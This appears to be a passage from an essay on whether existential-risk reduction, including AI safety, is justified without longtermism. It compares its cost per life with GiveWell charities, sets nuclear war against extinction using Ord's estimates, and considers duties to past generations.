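If the $400 billion programme cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves at least five million people worldwide in expectation, at up to $80,000 each. That is a bargain for a government that will pay $7 million or more to save one of its citizens. But GiveWell's charities save a life for about $5,000, so they would save 16 times as many people with the same money. Even if the programme cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, it costs about $16,000 per life. A donor who cares equally about everyone now alive should still give to GiveWell's charities, unless some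 parts of the programme are much more cost-effective than the average.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) is more optimistic. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, he argues that people who worry about AI or pandemics can simply say that these hazards might kill you and everyone you know, and shouldn't begin with the moral importance of someone living in the year 30,000. He thinks longtermists and thoughtful "short-termists" would rarely act differently in practice.

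To make longtermists disagree with people who count only the living, Alexander has to invent a choice between certainly saving a billion people from poverty and a 1 per cent chance of preventing a war that would kill all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living, while a longtermist would much prefer the chance to prevent the war. Alexander doubts that anyone will ever face this choice, because nobody can end the poverty of a billion people with certainty.

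However, his own figures suggest that more ordinary disagreements are possible. He calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction is worth as much as saving about 7,000 living people, which GiveWell-style charities could do for $30 million. He expects that $30 million spent on preventing extinction would buy a much better chance than that. But Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI, which they offer as a minimum, implies a chance of only about three in ten million for the same money. In that case, someone who counts only people now alive would give the $30 million to global health, while a longtermist would spend it on AI safety.

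MacAskill replied to Alexander that any agreement between the two groups is fragile. If people support AI safety only because they are afraid of dying, they may decide that the benefits of advanced AI are worth the risk and try to speed up its development. A rough calculation supports him. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's eight billion. Suppose safe, advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths. If we count only the number of living people saved, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A reduction of one percentage point would then justify a delay of about 16 months, whereas Bostrom argues that on the total view it would justify more than ten million years.

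### Near-extinction and extinction

Setting future people aside also changes which disasters matter most. A war that kills 99 per cent of eight billion people kills 7.92 billion, and extinction kills only 80 million more. Parfit's final one per cent of deaths would then be no worse than any other one per cent. If an event that kills 99 per cent of people were even slightly more likely than one that kills everyone, it would be the greater danger.

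This makes nuclear war a higher priority. Ord's estimates give nuclear war less than a hundredth of the combined existential risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. But a 5 per cent chance of killing five billion people is 250 million expected deaths. If existential catastrophes from pandemics and AI would kill everyone, Ord's estimates imply 240 million expected deaths from pandemics and 800 million from AI, so nuclear war accounts for about a fifth of the total. This share is rough because it leaves out pandemics and AI disasters that would kill billions without ending humanity. Shulman and Thornley similarly expect that a strong longtermist government with the same budget would move some money from nuclear war to AI and pandemics.

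Not everyone who rejects longtermism will accept this ranking. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 per cent of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Many people seem to care about humanity's survival when they think about it, but it is hard to tell how much they would pay to protect it.

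Counting only early deaths leaves out part of what would be bad about extinction. Suppose everyone became permanently infertile but lived out a normal lifespan in good health. Humanity would end in about a century. Most people would think this was terrible, but someone who cares only about how long living people survive would have no objection.

### Duties to the past, virtue and cosmic significance

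Ord offers three reasons for concern that could explain this reaction without counting future lives. We inherited our languages, knowledge and institutions from about 10,000 generations of people, and he thinks we would fail them if we let everything they built end. He also thinks humanity shows a serious lack of patience, prudence and wisdom if it risks its whole future. Finally, Earth may be the only place in the universe with intelligent life, in which case our extinction would leave nobody to understand the universe or shape it for the better.

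The duty to the past doesn't depend on new technology, since people can preserve music and laws without leaving Earth. It also restores much of the difference between Parfit's two wars, because the survivors of the 99 per cent war could carry on at least some of what they had inherited. But it isn't clear how strong the duty is. We rightly ignore many of our ancestors' wishes, and few people would let a child die of malaria to preserve a poem.

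The argument from virtue still requires us to estimate the stakes and the danger, because a risk is imprudent only if we could lose something important and the danger is large enough to matter. The argument from cosmic significance depends on whether we are alone in the universe. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord gave good reasons to think we might be, but someone could accept that and still doubt that a universe without observers is any worse, apart from the harm to the people who died.

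None of the three reasons establishes whether a government should spend $1 billion or $100 billion, or how much a given sum should reduce the risk. They might persuade people to pay for refuges, but they can't replace a number in Shulman and Thornley's calculation. Ord says the case based on the future inspires him most. He gives the proceeds of his book on existential risk to organisations that work on the long-term future, but his donations from his own income go to global health.
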